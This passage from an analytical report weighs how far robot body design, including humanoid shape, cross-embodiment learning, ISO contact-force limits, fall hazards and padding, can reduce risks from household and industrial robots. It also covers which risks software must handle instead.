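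After ten generations, the successful lineages also needed on average half as much practice to reach a fixed standard, even though the program selected only for performance at the end of training. Gupta and colleagues suggest that evolution had found bodies that were more stable and used less energy, and that such bodies are easier to control. Energy use per unit of mass did fall over the generations, and the more efficient bodies learned faster. This is a correlation, since the researchers did not vary stability or efficiency separately, but it fits well with the evidence from the passive walkers.

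The human shape had no special advantage in this experiment. The successful bodies included ones with two, three and four legs, some with arms and some without. Those from rough ground were longer and lower than those from flat ground, whereas a humanoid is tall and has a small base. But these simulated bodies had no proper hands, and their tasks involved pushing rather than grasping, so the experiment is weak evidence about housework. The controllers also all started untrained, whereas today's robot foundation models are first trained on large amounts of text and images, which might make the choice of body less important.

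Researchers at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam have studied the same idea with simulated robots made of blocks and hinges. Gupta and colleagues call a body "intelligent" if it helps a controller learn new tasks. The Amsterdam group instead measures the "learning delta", the robot's score on one task after learning minus its score before.

The shapes that did best differed between studies. Luo, Zeeuwe and Eiben (2021), in *Gait-learning with morphologically evolving robots generated by L-system*, rewarded speed alone, and most of their robots evolved into a single long limb, like a snake. Luo, Stuurman and colleagues (2021), in *The Effects of Learning in Morphologically Evolving Robot Systems*, rewarded robots for moving accurately towards targets in three directions. With learning switched on, their robots became more symmetrical and grew more limbs. The second study also encoded bodies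 differently, so the task may not explain the whole difference. In both studies, the learning delta (how much learning improved a robot's performance) rose steadily over 30 generations.

A rising delta might mean that the bodies were getting easier to control, or that the inherited controllers were becoming better starting points for learning. *Enhancing robot evolution through Lamarckian principles* (Luo, Miras and colleagues, 2023) tested these explanations by giving each new robot a random body but keeping its inherited controller. The delta still rose, but less steeply, so the body's shape accounted for part of the improvement. The researchers attribute the rest to controllers that had become robust enough to cope with bodies they had not evolved in.

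### Moving skills from one body to another

Researchers try to produce that kind of robustness deliberately through cross-embodiment learning, which trains one control system on data from several kinds of robot. This is hard because the same command has different effects in different bodies. Bending the third joint by ten degrees may raise the hand of one arm but twist the wrist of another, and some robots may not have a third joint.

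The idea became popular with Open X-Embodiment, a collection of over a million recorded episodes from 22 kinds of robot that Google DeepMind and a large group of academic laboratories released in 2023. For laboratories with little data of their own, a model trained on the collection succeeded about 50 percent more often on average than the models they had been using. When a laboratory already had plenty of data, only a much larger model improved with the pooled data.

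Parakh, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2025) point out in *AnyBody* that researchers usually test these models on robots that also appear in the training data. Such results show that data from other bodies can help a familiar robot, but they don't show how the model would do with an unfamiliar one.

For walking, the evidence is fairly encouraging. *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025) generated 1,012 simulated robots (348 humanoids, 332 with four legs and 332 with six), varying the sizes of their parts, the number of knees in each leg and how far the joints could bend. It set aside a fifth of the robots for testing and trained a separate expert controller for each of the others. A single network then learned to imitate all the experts. The network receives a description of every joint and its motor, along with the joint's current state. It combines these into a summary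 of the whole body and then computes a command for each joint in turn, so it can control robots with different numbers of joints.

The team then repeated the imitation step with different numbers of training robots. Using all the available robots instead of 5 percent of them (for humanoids, 280 bodies instead of roughly 14) as much as doubled the score on unfamiliar robots of the same class. Adding bodies improved performance on new ones more than adding data from a small, fixed set of bodies did. Four-legged and six-legged robots stopped improving at around 100 training bodies, but humanoids were still improving at 280. The researchers think this is because humanoids are less stable and harder to control, which agrees with what Gupta and colleagues found about stability.

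The final network was trained only on 817 simulated bodies, but it also worked on two physical robots from the Chinese maker Unitree with no further training. Under its control, the four-legged Go2 walked over grass and cobblestones. When the researchers reduced the range of motion of one of its knees by 20 percent, the robot limped but stayed stable. The H1 humanoid walked forwards and backwards in a laboratory using the same network.

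This is the strongest evidence of transfer to new bodies, but it covers only walking. The simulated test robots came from the same generator as the training robots, so they were new combinations of familiar features. Walking robots also have a lot in common, since they all push against the ground and have to keep their balance.

Skill at handling objects transfers between bodies much less well. *AnyBody* is a set of simulated tests in which a robot has to reach a point or push a block from left to right. Parakh and colleagues trained controllers on several bodies at once, then tried them on a new one without further training. In the easiest tests, the new robot was a resized version of the training robots. In the middle group, it combined familiar parts in a new way, such as a known arm with a different tool. In the hardest tests, it had a new structure.

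The best shared controllers usually matched or beat controllers trained for one robot when tested on bodies they had trained with. They also did well on a new version of a simple arm with three joints, but they mostly failed on other new bodies. After training on nine kinds of arm, they succeeded 0 percent of the time at pushing a block with a tenth, the WidowX. Extra practice on the new robot helped, but after 30,000 steps the shared controllers still performed worse than a controller trained for that robot alone.

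These controllers may have failed because they trained on too few bodies, ten or fewer at a time. Even the four-legged walkers kept improving as the number of training bodies rose to about 100. The arm controllers also trained from scratch and without cameras, so a large model with broad earlier training might still succeed. But their failure shows that training on several arms is not enough by itself to produce a controller that works on any arm.

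*Intelligence Across Embodiments* (Ai, Christensen and Su, September 2026) argued that developers should treat variety of bodies as a resource to scale up, alongside variety of tasks and surroundings. It is a position paper with no new experiments, and Ai was also the first author of the locomotion study, so it is not independent support. Its most useful point is about testing, where calling a robot "unseen" means little unless the researchers also report how it differs from the training robots.

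They also distinguish two levels of transfer. A new arm may be able to make the same motion with different joint angles, or it may need a different strategy. For example, one robot can unfold a shirt by shaking it, while a weaker one has to unfold it slowly, piece by piece. A limit on speed or strength could force a robot to change strategy in this way. Good results with new arms of similar ability would not show that a model could make that change.

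### How π0.5 uses data from other robots

The best evidence on large models comes from π0.5, the Physical Intelligence model that can tidy kitchens and bedrooms it has never seen. *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot on a wheeled base that can work for 10 to 15 minutes on an instruction such as "clean the kitchen". The model first chooses the next subtask in words, such as "pick up the plate", and then produces the movements for it. It can learn how to grasp from data collected on simple arms fixed to a table, and learn which object to pick up next from web images and people's spoken instructions.

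The figure of 97.6 percent for data from other sources covers only the first phase of training, so it understates the target robot's importance. In a second phase, the developers specialised the model for mobile robots, using the most relevant data. They had also recorded about 400 hours of such robots working in real homes. Black and colleagues report that their comparisons show the other sources were essential for working in new homes, but the model was still trained on a substantial amount of data from mobile robots.

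The tests used new homes but a type of robot that π0.5 had already trained on. They therefore show that experience from many bodies can reduce how much data a particular body needs, but not that the model could control a humanoid without first training on one.

Even so, 400 hours is not much. Ten robots with operators working 40 hours a week could record that much data in a week, although taking them to enough different homes would take longer. If a humanoid needed a similar amount, a company that had trained its model on other robots could adapt it quite quickly. But a humanoid would probably need more, because the model would also have to keep the robot balanced while its arms were moving.

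### The case for the human shape

The practical argument for humanoids is that the built world is designed for people. Stairs, door handles, high shelves and power tools suit a body of roughly human size with two legs and two hands. A robot with that body could take over many jobs without anyone rebuilding the workplace. Ai and colleagues describe humans as an "existence proof" that one body can have very broad physical abilities.

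Most of this advantage comes from having arms at the right height and hands that fit the tools. Legs let a robot climb stairs and step over things. That matters in a two-storey house or on a building site, but much less in a warehouse or a hospital, which have flat floors and lifts. Wheeled robots can already get around many public buildings because those buildings have wheelchair access.

The second argument for the humanoid shape is that it makes recordings of people more useful for training. A humanoid has roughly the same joints as a person, so software can convert a recording of human movement into joint positions for the robot, a process called motion retargeting. Figure used recordings like these to train its humanoid to balance. Companies also hope to teach robots manual skills from video of people at work, which is far more plentiful than recordings of robots. A wheeled robot with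 two arms can use some of the same material, but not the leg movements, and a robot with simple grippers can't copy what each finger does.

This advantage may not last. Ai and colleagues cite a 2025 study finding that human demonstrations help a model more after it has trained on a broad range of robots. A model that has learned to relate many different bodies can treat the human body as just another body. If that holds up, robots won't need to resemble people as closely to learn from them. Developers can also have the model learn the path of the hand or the movement of the object, and have each robot compute its own joint angles. Ai and colleagues warn that these shortcuts fail when a task depends on the whole body or on how quickly the robot can react.

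Humanoids are also easy to steer remotely, because the robot can copy the operator's movements. This is useful for collecting training data and for taking over when the robot gets stuck. But there are cheap alternatives for robots with other shapes. In the 2024 project Mobile ALOHA, the operator of a two-armed robot on wheels moves a pair of "leader" arms with the same joints as the robot's, and the robot's arms follow. Other researchers record people doing the task with a handheld version of the robot's gripper, which produces training data without a robot.

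Ai and colleagues doubt that the human form is best for every task, given the variety of bodies in nature. They also think that systems that rely on a resemblance to humans will work well at first but may limit progress later. This second claim is more speculative because it is based on the history of computer vision and chess, where learned methods overtook hand-designed ones, and robotics may not follow the same path while robot data is so scarce.

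### Touch, wheels and Brooks's prediction

Rodney Brooks, who argued in 1991 that intelligence needs a body, is now a prominent critic of humanoids. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, published on his website in September 2025, he argues that companies hoping to teach robot hands from video are collecting the wrong data. Video doesn't record touch, which people depend on heavily when they handle things. A human hand has about 17,000 sensors for light touch, and Brooks describes an experiment in which a person with numbed fingertips took about four times as long as usual to light a match.

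Brooks adds that deep learning succeeded with speech and images partly because engineers had spent decades working out how to capture and prepare the signals, and that no comparable tradition exists for touch. He expects today's humanoids to remain clumsy with their hands despite the money companies are spending on them. In about 15 years, he predicts, successful robots will still be called humanoids, but they will have wheels, varying numbers of arms, and often simple grippers instead of five-fingered hands. He also objects to legs because a falling robot could injure someone. Brooks has a commercial interest here, as a co-founder of Robust.AI, which makes wheeled robots for warehouses.

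The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Figure's Helix 02, which emptied and refilled a dishwasher, uses touch sensors as well as cameras. That supports Brooks's view that touch matters, but it also suggests that humanoid makers can respond to his criticism faster than he expected. However, loading dishes takes much less dexterity than lighting a match.

Two other results count somewhat against Brooks. According to Ai and colleagues, Dyna Robotics found in 2026 that training on more human video improves a robot's performance, once the model has also been trained for that specific robot. Generalist AI reported that a model trained with many kinds of hands and tools can adapt to new ones. So video seems to teach robots something useful about handling objects. But both companies were reporting on their own systems, and neither result, as Ai and colleagues describe it, amounts to human-level dexterity.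 Brooks could still be right that the finest skills need touch, even if he is wrong about the value of video.

His prediction about wheels looks more accurate so far. π0.5 and Mobile ALOHA both used arms on a wheeled base, and the Chinese company Galbot sells a two-armed wheeled robot for shops and factories, a type that some people already call humanoid. Wheels keep a robot upright without constant corrections, so its developers can concentrate on its arms. But legged humanoids still attract a great deal of investment, and it is much too early to test a forecast for 2040.

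### What a ban on humanoids would hold back

Skills now transfer well between walking robots of broadly similar design. Data from other robots also helps large models learn to handle objects, provided the models are also trained on the robot they will control. Small controllers trained from scratch, at least, do poorly on an arm they weren't trained on. Nobody has shown that a model can learn housework on a wheeled robot and then do it equally well on a legged one without further training.

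A ban on one body shape would hold back less as transfer between bodies improves. A company could train its model on wheeled robots and fixed arms, then move it into a humanoid wherever that was legal. It could also use simulation to prepare the software for controlling legs. The H1 test shows that a network can learn to control a physical humanoid without any practice on one, if the task is ordinary walking. A ban on selling or even owning humanoids would barely affect that research.

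If skills learned on other robots transfer poorly to humanoids, the ban would hold back humanoids more effectively, because a company that had never been allowed to use them would have little to start from. The ban would do much less to slow the automation of physical work, because wheeled robots would keep learning from their own experience and could do most jobs on flat floors. The main losses would be work on stairs and rough ground, and some of the benefit of human movement data, which wheeled robots can't use as easily.

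A ban on every mobile robot with arms would hinder developers much more. They would still have simulation, as well as the fixed arms and web data that contributed to π0.5's first phase of training, but they would lose the hours of practice in real homes. The ban would also cover many non-humanoid machines, including slow ones that help disabled people.

If Brooks is right about touch, the scarce resources would be touch-sensitive hands and recordings of what they sense. A government that wanted to slow down robot dexterity would then have to restrict sensitive hands on every kind of robot, rather than legs. That would also hamper work on artificial hands for amputees, since some designs, including the elastic one that Hoffmann and Pfeifer describe, can be used for both robots and prostheses.

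## Which dangers can the design of the body reduce?

Limits on a robot's body are most useful for preventing injuries from contact. Safety engineers call a design inherently safe when it removes a hazard from the machine itself instead of relying on a fence, a warning or a program to contain it. The main hazard in a robot is energy. A light arm with a small motor can't hit anyone very hard, whatever its software does.

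Early industrial robots were heavy enough to kill. *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (Posch, 2026) describes deaths in 1979, 1981 and 1984, the first at a Ford plant in Michigan. Factories still usually keep such machines in cages. A cage doesn't suit a robot that has to pass parts to a worker or load a dishwasher, so over the past two decades manufacturers have developed collaborative robots, or cobots, with light limbs and rounded edges. The safety rules for cobots set exact limits on how hard a robot may hit a person.

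### How fast a robot may hit someone

The limits on how hard a robot may hit a person come from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published in 2016. It describes four ways for a robot to work near people. In three of them, the robot stops, keeps its distance or moves only when a person guides it by hand. The fourth, called power and force limiting, allows contact but restricts its force. In 2025 ISO copied these limits unchanged into ISO 10218-2, its standard for installing industrial robots.

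In *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026) reconstruct the reasoning behind the limits. They model a collision as two masses, the robot part and the body part it hits, with the flesh between them acting as a spring. Suppose a 3 kg robot part moving at 1 metre per second hits a 1 kg body part at rest. The flesh compresses until both masses are moving together at 0.75 metres per second. The robot part had 1.5 joules of kinetic energy before the collision and the two masses now have 1.125 joules between them, so the compressed flesh holds the other 0.375 joules. The force is greatest at this moment, and whether the two then bounce apart doesn't affect the limit.

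In general, the flesh stores ½μv² joules, where v is the speed of approach and μ is the "reduced mass", the product of the two masses divided by their sum. A spring of stiffness k under a force F stores F²/2k. Setting these equal gives the highest permitted speed:

v = F/√(μk)

*Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) lists the ISO/TS 15066 values for each part of the body. For the chest, the permitted force is 140 newtons if the robot keeps pressing and 280 newtons in an impact shorter than half a second. The chest's stiffness is 25 newtons per millimetre and its mass is 40 kg. A 5 kg robot part then gives a reduced mass of 4.4 kg and a top speed of 0.84 metres per second, while a 20 kg part gives a reduced mass of 13.3 kg and a top speed of 0.48 metres per second. In both cases the chest absorbs about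 1.6 joules, roughly the energy of an apple that has fallen one metre.

These masses are "effective" masses, meaning the weight the person would feel behind the blow. The specification estimates this by adding the mass of the robot's load to half the mass of its moving parts, so an arm with 8 kg of moving parts and a 1 kg load counts as 5 kg. Zanella and colleagues report that the estimate is often too high, which slows the robot unnecessarily, but too low in some postures.

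The table applies the same formula to a chest and a hand, with speeds in metres per second. For the trapped cases, it follows Zanella and colleagues in treating a body part that cannot recoil as infinitely heavy. ISO/TS 15066 does not include this adjustment.

| Part of the body | Hit by a 5 kg robot part | Hit by a 20 kg robot part |
|---|---|---|
| Chest, free to move back | 0.84 | 0.48 |
| Chest, against a wall | 0.79 | 0.40 |
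| Hand, free to move back | 1.40 | 1.34 |
| Hand, trapped on a table | 0.46 | 0.23 |

The robot's mass makes hardly any difference when it hits a free hand, because the hand is so light that any robot knocks it aside, but it makes a large difference when the hand is trapped. Speed matters in every case, because halving it cuts the collision energy to a quarter, while halving the robot's mass cuts the energy to half at best. A regulator who could limit only one would do better to limit speed.

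Limiting the force of a possible collision slows the robot's work. A person walks at about 1.4 metres per second, and a robot that might bump into someone's chest has to move at roughly a third to two-thirds of that speed. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) points out that most methods of power and force limiting assume contact is always possible, so the robot moves slowly even when nobody is near. Some researchers let the robot speed up when people are far away, which recovers much of the lost time but makes people's safety depend on the sensors and software that measure the distance.

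According to the same paper, the final draft of the revised ISO 10218-2 includes a simpler option, which treats any contact as safe if the robot is moving at less than 0.25 metres per second. This rule is nearly consistent with the formula, although a 20 kg robot part that trapped a hand at that speed would slightly exceed the limit.

### How much the contact limits protect

The limits are pain thresholds. Researchers at the University of Mainz pressed on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and recorded when the pressure began to hurt. Since pain usually starts well before injury, a robot that stays within the limits should not injure a healthy adult. The tests did not include children or frail old people, who are among those most likely to meet a household robot. ISO 10218-2 also does not cover places open to the public or to adults who aren't working there (ISO, 2025).

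The permitted force also assumes blunt contact. Whether a contact hurts depends on pressure, which is force divided by area, so a push that is safe from a padded forearm may be unsafe from the tip of a screwdriver. *Energy-Based Injury Protection Database* (2026), which measured injuries from shearing contacts using pig tissue in place of human hands and fingers, notes that energy limits for sharp and pointed objects are still missing. The difference a tool can make is partly why the 2025 revision of ISO 10218-2 no longer describes any robot as collaborative and uses the term only for a particular application, including its tools, loads and surroundings.

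Strength is harder to limit than speed, because many useful jobs take more force than the limits allow. Digit, a two-legged warehouse robot from Agility Robotics, lifts boxes of up to 16 kg. Holding up a 16 kg box takes 157 newtons, more than the 140 newtons that a robot may press against a person's chest. In t3n's *Warum humanoide Roboter ihre eigenen Sicherheitsregeln brauchen*, a German version of an MIT Technology Review article, Agility's chief technology officer Pras Velagapudi says that a blow to the throat with a fraction of the force needed to carry a 22 kg load could seriously injure someone.

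Vermeer and colleagues at RAND propose an elder-care robot that could not grip hard enough to hurt the person it lifts. This design faces the same difficulty. Lifting a 60 kg person takes almost 600 newtons. A designer can make that painless by spreading the force over broad, padded arms, but the motors would still be strong enough to injure someone if the robot pushed with its elbow. A cap on joint torque low enough to prevent such an injury would probably also prevent the robot from lifting the person.

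Many robots rely on software to stay within speed and force limits. Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi propose a controller that makes an arm yield when pushed, as if it were lighter than it is, which allows it to move faster under the formula. The arm's real mass does not change, so the protection disappears if the controller fails. For protection that does not depend on software, a designer has to choose motors and gears that cannot exceed the limits. Gears that lower a joint's top speed also increase the force it can exert, so reducing both requires a less powerful motor.

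### Falling robots and the emergency stop

The contact formula covers a limb that swings or pushes, but a robot on two legs can also fall on someone. If it weighs 70 kg and its centre of mass drops by 0.75 metres, it releases 70 × 9.81 × 0.75, or about 515 joules. That is more than 300 times the limit for energy absorbed by the chest in a collision. The floor and the robot's frame would absorb most of it, but even one percent reaching a person's chest would be three times the limit.

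No plausible weight cap would bring a fall within the pain limits. Shrinking the robot helps more than lightening it, because a smaller robot is both lighter and closer to the ground. A half-scale copy of the 70 kg robot would weigh about 9 kg and its centre of mass would fall half as far, so it would release a sixteenth of the energy, about 32 joules. But it would be roughly as tall as a kitchen counter and unable to do most of the work people want a humanoid for.

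An emergency stop is less safe on a humanoid than on a fixed arm because the humanoid can fall. When someone presses the stop on a fixed arm, the power goes off and the brakes hold the arm still. A humanoid needs power to keep its balance, so without it the legs go slack and the robot collapses. If it has brakes and they lock the joints in mid-step, it topples over. Aaron Prather, a director at the standards organisation ASTM International, told MIT Technology Review that cutting the power could therefore be more dangerous than letting the robot carry on.

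Agility's answer is to delay the power cut. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* describes a "Category 1" stop, in which the motors keep their power while the robot slows down and lose it only afterwards. Velagapudi suggests that a robot could use the time to put down its load and get onto its hands and knees. Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*, reports that by September 2026 Agility had a humanoid that drops to its knees when a person comes near. Kneeling leaves the robot a much shorter distance to fall, but it will get less work done if it kneels every time someone approaches.

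A controlled stop needs a charged battery, intact joints and a working controller, and people tend to press the emergency stop when one of those has failed. Cutting the power to a fixed arm protects against bad software, but a legged robot needs good software to stop safely. Its body therefore cannot provide the guarantee against bad software that makes inherently safe design attractive.

Engineers have made progress on softening falls, though mostly to protect the robot. *SafeFall* (2025) trained a humanoid in simulation to fall more softly. Over more than 5,000 falls, its peak contact force was 68 percent lower than with its usual controller. The robot typically pulls in its legs to lower its hips, then turns and stretches out an arm to shield its head. The outstretched arm could hit someone standing close by, however.

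*Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety* (2026) tested padding on a real humanoid that slipped, tripped over obstacles and lost power. The padding needs no software, so it still works when the robot's other systems have failed. It reduced the area of the robot's surface under pressures above 10 megapascals from 675 to 143 square centimetres. But 10 megapascals is 1,000 newtons per square centimetre, more than three times the pressure if the entire 280 newtons permitted in an impact with a person's chest acted on one square centimetre. The experiment shows that padding can protect the robot, but the effect on a person underneath it has yet to be measured.

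### A standard for robots that balance

ISO is writing a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for robots that fall over without power. According to the original proposal, which the British trade association MTA published, the existing standards are not enough. ISO 10218 covers industrial robots but not the dangers that arise when they move from place to place. ISO 3691-4, for driverless industrial trucks, excludes robots that balance, and ISO 13482, for service robots, does not cover industrial sites.

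According to ISO, the new standard is now a committee draft. It will cover industrial robots with "actively controlled stability", which need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. They may have any number of legs, wheels or arms. Because this definition is based on the physical property that causes the danger, it includes a four-legged robot and one that balances on two wheels, but excludes a humanoid torso on a stable four-wheeled base.

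ZDNet Korea (2026) reports that more than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on the standard, which they began in May 2025 and hope to publish in about May 2028. Carole Franklin, who directs standards work at the Association for Advancing Automation, an American trade group, calls this schedule fast for a standard, but it is slow compared with the industry. China's industry ministry expects the country to make more than 100,000 humanoids in 2026, and many of those would be about two years old when the standard appears.

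Federico Vicentini of the robot maker Boston Dynamics, who leads the ISO working group, says the group wants to standardise the goal and leave the method to the designer. A maker will probably be able to comply with wheels, a robot that crouches, a soft shell or some combination. This avoids tying the rules to today's designs, but it also means the standard is unlikely to set simple height or weight limits that a customs officer could check.

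The standard also excludes homes and other non-industrial settings, for which ISO refers readers to standards such as ISO 13482. It does not cover robots that an operator steers at all times, even in a factory. It will be voluntary, although Franklin expects customers and regulators to demand it.

### Soft bodies, light drives and wheels

The best-known attempt at an inherently safe humanoid is NEO, a household robot from the American company 1X. 1X wraps the robot in a soft polymer lattice and covers its joints so that they can't pinch fingers. Its motors move the limbs through tendons, with much less gearing than usual. 1X's *NEO's Hands* explains that other robot hands commonly have gear ratios of 100:1 or 200:1, and that friction in the gears prevents the motor from sensing contact at the fingers.

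Low gearing also reduces the force of an accidental blow. When an arm hits something, its spinning motors have to stop too. Gearing multiplies their inertia (their resistance to stopping) at the joint by the square of the gear ratio, so a ratio of 100:1 multiplies it by 10,000. An arm with little gearing therefore acts much lighter in a collision, and it can move faster under the contact formula.

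These choices have not made NEO especially weak. Fortune (2026) reports that it can carry about 55 pounds (25 kg), although it moves slowly, runs for four hours on a charge and sometimes falls over. A 25 kg load dropped from one metre would land with about 245 joules of energy, so a soft robot can still be dangerous because of what it is carrying.

The repair website iFixit lists the manufacturer's figures, including a walking speed of 1.4 metres per second and a "head injury criterion" below 250. This criterion comes from car crash testing and depends on how sharply the head accelerates. It measures injury rather than pain and does not cover crushing or blows to the rest of the body. The figure also means little without the details of the collision.

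The contact formula gives a rough estimate of the padding needed. If a padded robot with an effective mass of 20 kg walked into someone's chest at 1.4 metres per second, the padding would have to compress by about 8 centimetres to keep the force below 280 newtons. That is a lot of padding for a robot whose arms must fit into cupboards, so a soft robot will probably also have to slow down near people.

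Padding that also detects contact can be thinner. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) measured collisions with two common cobot arms. With a protective skin wired to the emergency stop, an arm could move at 0.45 metres per second where it might trap someone, compared with the 0.13 metres per second that ISO/TS 15066 prescribes. This works because a fixed arm is safe once it stops, so the result does not apply to a humanoid that might fall when its power goes off.

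1X has also restricted its robots from handling heavy, sharp or hot objects, according to the law firm Hill Dickinson's *Humanoid robots and the law* (2026). The firm describes this as a limit on the robot's physical capabilities, which may be true for heavy objects. The restrictions on sharp and hot objects must depend mainly on software or on instructions to the robot's operators, because a hand that can hold a spoon can also hold a knife, and the hand's design doesn't determine whether a pan is hot.

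Other companies avoid falls by using wheels instead of legs. Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans*, a report from the Wall Street Journal, describes robots from the Californian company Dexmate with long arms on a wheeled base. The base holds the battery and electronics, which keeps the centre of mass low, and a co-founder promises that the robot will not fall. Cobot, another maker of wheeled robots, also limits them to walking speed and a moderate grip, enough to push hospital carts.

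A wheeled robot can't use stairs or cross rough ground. But wheels have the large advantage of making the emergency stop useful again, because cutting the power makes the robot safer. The heavy base is a smaller drawback, which puts more mass behind a collision. Under the formula, even an infinitely heavy robot may move at 0.28 metres per second when it touches a chest that is free to move, so a wheeled robot can manage this risk by slowing down.

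The German company Neura Robotics has kept the legs on its 176-pound (80 kg) humanoid, 4NE1. Its founder told the Journal that if a knee stops responding, the robot tries to recover its balance, and if it can't, it collapses onto itself like an imploding building. This should keep most of the fall's energy away from anyone standing a step or two back, though it doesn't reduce that energy. It will not help someone leaning over the robot or holding its hand.

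Limits on a robot's strength and speed can also make people less safe. Noble Machines, a Californian company that builds a two-legged robot for mines and construction sites, argues that the greatest safety benefit comes from sending the robot where a person would otherwise have to go. A weak, slow robot couldn't do that work, so a universal cap on strength might prevent some injuries from robots while leaving people in jobs that injure them more often.

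### What has gone wrong so far

Humanoid makers told the Journal in July 2026 that they knew of no one seriously injured or killed by a humanoid. They have an interest in saying so, but no case in the press coverage described here contradicts them. However, the record is short and comes partly from robots that work behind barriers, such as Digit, which works inside a Plexiglas cage at one car-parts factory.

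In the best-known incident, shown in a video that spread in June 2026, a humanoid in a clown wig kicked a boy in the stomach during a show at a tourist attraction in Xinjiang, in north-west China. NDTV's *Humanoid Robot In Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks Child In China, Video Viral* (2026) identifies the robot as a G1 from the Chinese maker Unitree. It quotes Shanghai Daily, which reported that the boy was not seriously hurt and that his mother complained about how slowly the staff reacted. A month earlier, a robot at a school sports day in the same region tripped, fell and began throwing kung-fu kicks at the performers around it, who backed away.

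Limits on the body could have made both robots less dangerous. Under the contact formula, a leg with an effective mass of 5 kg may hit an adult's abdomen at no more than about 1 metre per second, which is far too slow for a roundhouse kick. But a two-legged robot also needs fast legs to catch itself when it stumbles, so a strict cap on leg speed could prevent some kicks but cause some falls. At a show, it would be simpler to keep the audience out of reach.

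Other incidents caused no reported injury. The Journal mentions a humanoid that danced uncontrollably in a restaurant. Hill Dickinson cites reports of a malfunctioning robot that struck a refrigerator and narrowly missed an employee. At a trade fair in March 2025, a Digit that had been moving boxes without trouble collapsed face-first onto the concrete and dropped its load.

*Toward Machine Risk Perception* (2026) sorts 126 recorded events between people and humanoids by what went wrong. The largest group was falls onto a person, with 18 events. In 15 events the robot's arm or torso struck someone, in 10 a swinging leg did, and 12 involved crushing or pinching while handing over an object. Together these make up 44 percent of the total, and a lighter, slower or more stable body should make such accidents less harmful. A different body would often help less with the other categories, which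 include dropped objects, startled reactions and movements based on errors of perception. These figures are shares of recorded events, so they don't measure how often humanoids hurt people or how badly.

### Harm that takes very little force

A robot can satisfy every limit on contact and still cause the indirect harm that Alt and colleagues describe, such as by handing a knife to a toddler. Pouring bleach into a bucket of acidic cleaner also takes little strength, but it releases chlorine gas. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, imagine a care home resident who asks a robot for a bath that is "nice and toasty". Even the gentlest robot could scald that person, because turning a tap takes almost no force.

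Rachman and colleagues also calculate that a robot that acts as intended 99 percent of the time, and makes 10,000 movements a day, makes 100 mistakes a day. If the robot is light, slow and padded, most mistakes that end in a bump will do no harm. This is a strong argument for safe bodies while the software is still unreliable. But some of the 100 mistakes will involve hot water, medicines or a door left open at the top of the stairs, and the robot's weight and speed will make almost no difference to the harm these cause.

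A gentle body doesn't protect privacy. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* reports that 1X's robot NEO can do only the most basic tasks alone, such as opening a door. For longer chores, an employee in California takes control and can see and hear inside the home through the robot. 1X says this happens only at the customer's request and that customers can opt out of some data collection.

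Hardware limits could also help with privacy, though not the same ones that restrict speed and force. A maker could leave out the microphone, fit a shutter over the cameras or use sensors that measure distance without producing a recognisable picture. Each would make the robot less capable. For example, a robot with its cameras covered can't look for a dropped pill.

### Looking human

Makers can choose a robot's appearance separately from its size, strength or number of legs. They could put an expressive face on a weak robot with wheels, or leave the head off a strong one with legs. The possible harm from appearance is psychological, because people may trust the robot too much or become too attached to it.

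Prather, who chairs a study group on humanoids at the engineering organisation IEEE, told MIT Technology Review that people naturally treat robots that look like them as human, overestimate what they can do, and sometimes become less careful about safety as a result. By contrast, he said, nobody expects a self-service checkout to chat, because it is obviously a machine. The group recommends that a robot's appearance match its abilities. It also wants standards to include measures of "emotional safety", and suggests that they classify robots by ability, behaviour and use instead of appearance.

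Agility designed its robot to kneel so that it would not fall on people, but Tangermann's article describes the robot as cowering in fear. If a technology reporter can describe a safety stop that way, even half in jest, a lonely or confused person might well misread a robot's movements.

This is still weak evidence for restricting how robots look. Prather's account is an expert's judgement, and it doesn't separate the effect of a human-like body from that of a human-like voice. To separate them, researchers would have to give people the same robot with and without a face, keeping its behaviour and rate of mistakes the same, and see whether people stood closer to it or checked its work less often when it had a face. A rule against human-like faces would also be unpopular. Greta Hilburn, a design expert who surveyed non-engineers for the group, found that the great majority wanted robots that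 could make facial expressions and read people's.

China plans to regulate the effects of human-like robots without restricting their appearance. In December 2026 its industry ministry said it would seek public comment on a proposal for a mandatory ethics standard for humanoids. According to Global Times, the standard would limit emotional companionship and forbid robots to encourage emotional dependence. A robot would have to identify itself as a robot for as long as it was switched on. Users would have to confirm any intimate physical contact in advance, and could turn off the robot's "emotional mode" with one touch. The privacy rules would require informed consent, encrypted storage of biometric data and erasure of all data on the robot when its owner scraps it.

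Nearly all of the reported provisions concern what the robot does and what happens to its data. The main exception is a unique, tamper-proof identifier for each machine, and none of the provisions would stop a maker from giving a robot a lifelike face or hair. That seems reasonable, because a chatbot with no body can also encourage dependence, and a human-looking robot that only folds laundry may not. But the standard does not exist yet, and "encouraging dependence" will be much harder to measure than the force of a robot's arm against a person's chest.

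## Which dangers have to be dealt with in software?

Limits on weight and speed would not stop a robot from running a scalding bath or handing a toddler a knife. These dangers depend on who is nearby and what the robot is handling, which only its control system can take into account. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "semantic safety" for common-sense rules against such actions, which are too numerous to list in full. For example, a robot should not put a soft toy on a hot stove or serve peanuts to someone with a nut allergy.

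Whether an order is appropriate can also depend on the setting. Cutting through a table leg with a chainsaw makes sense for a demolition robot, but not for a robot butler clearing the dinner table. A limit on arm strength would apply equally to both robots, and it would stay the same when an update changed a robot's behaviour overnight.

### One robot, several models

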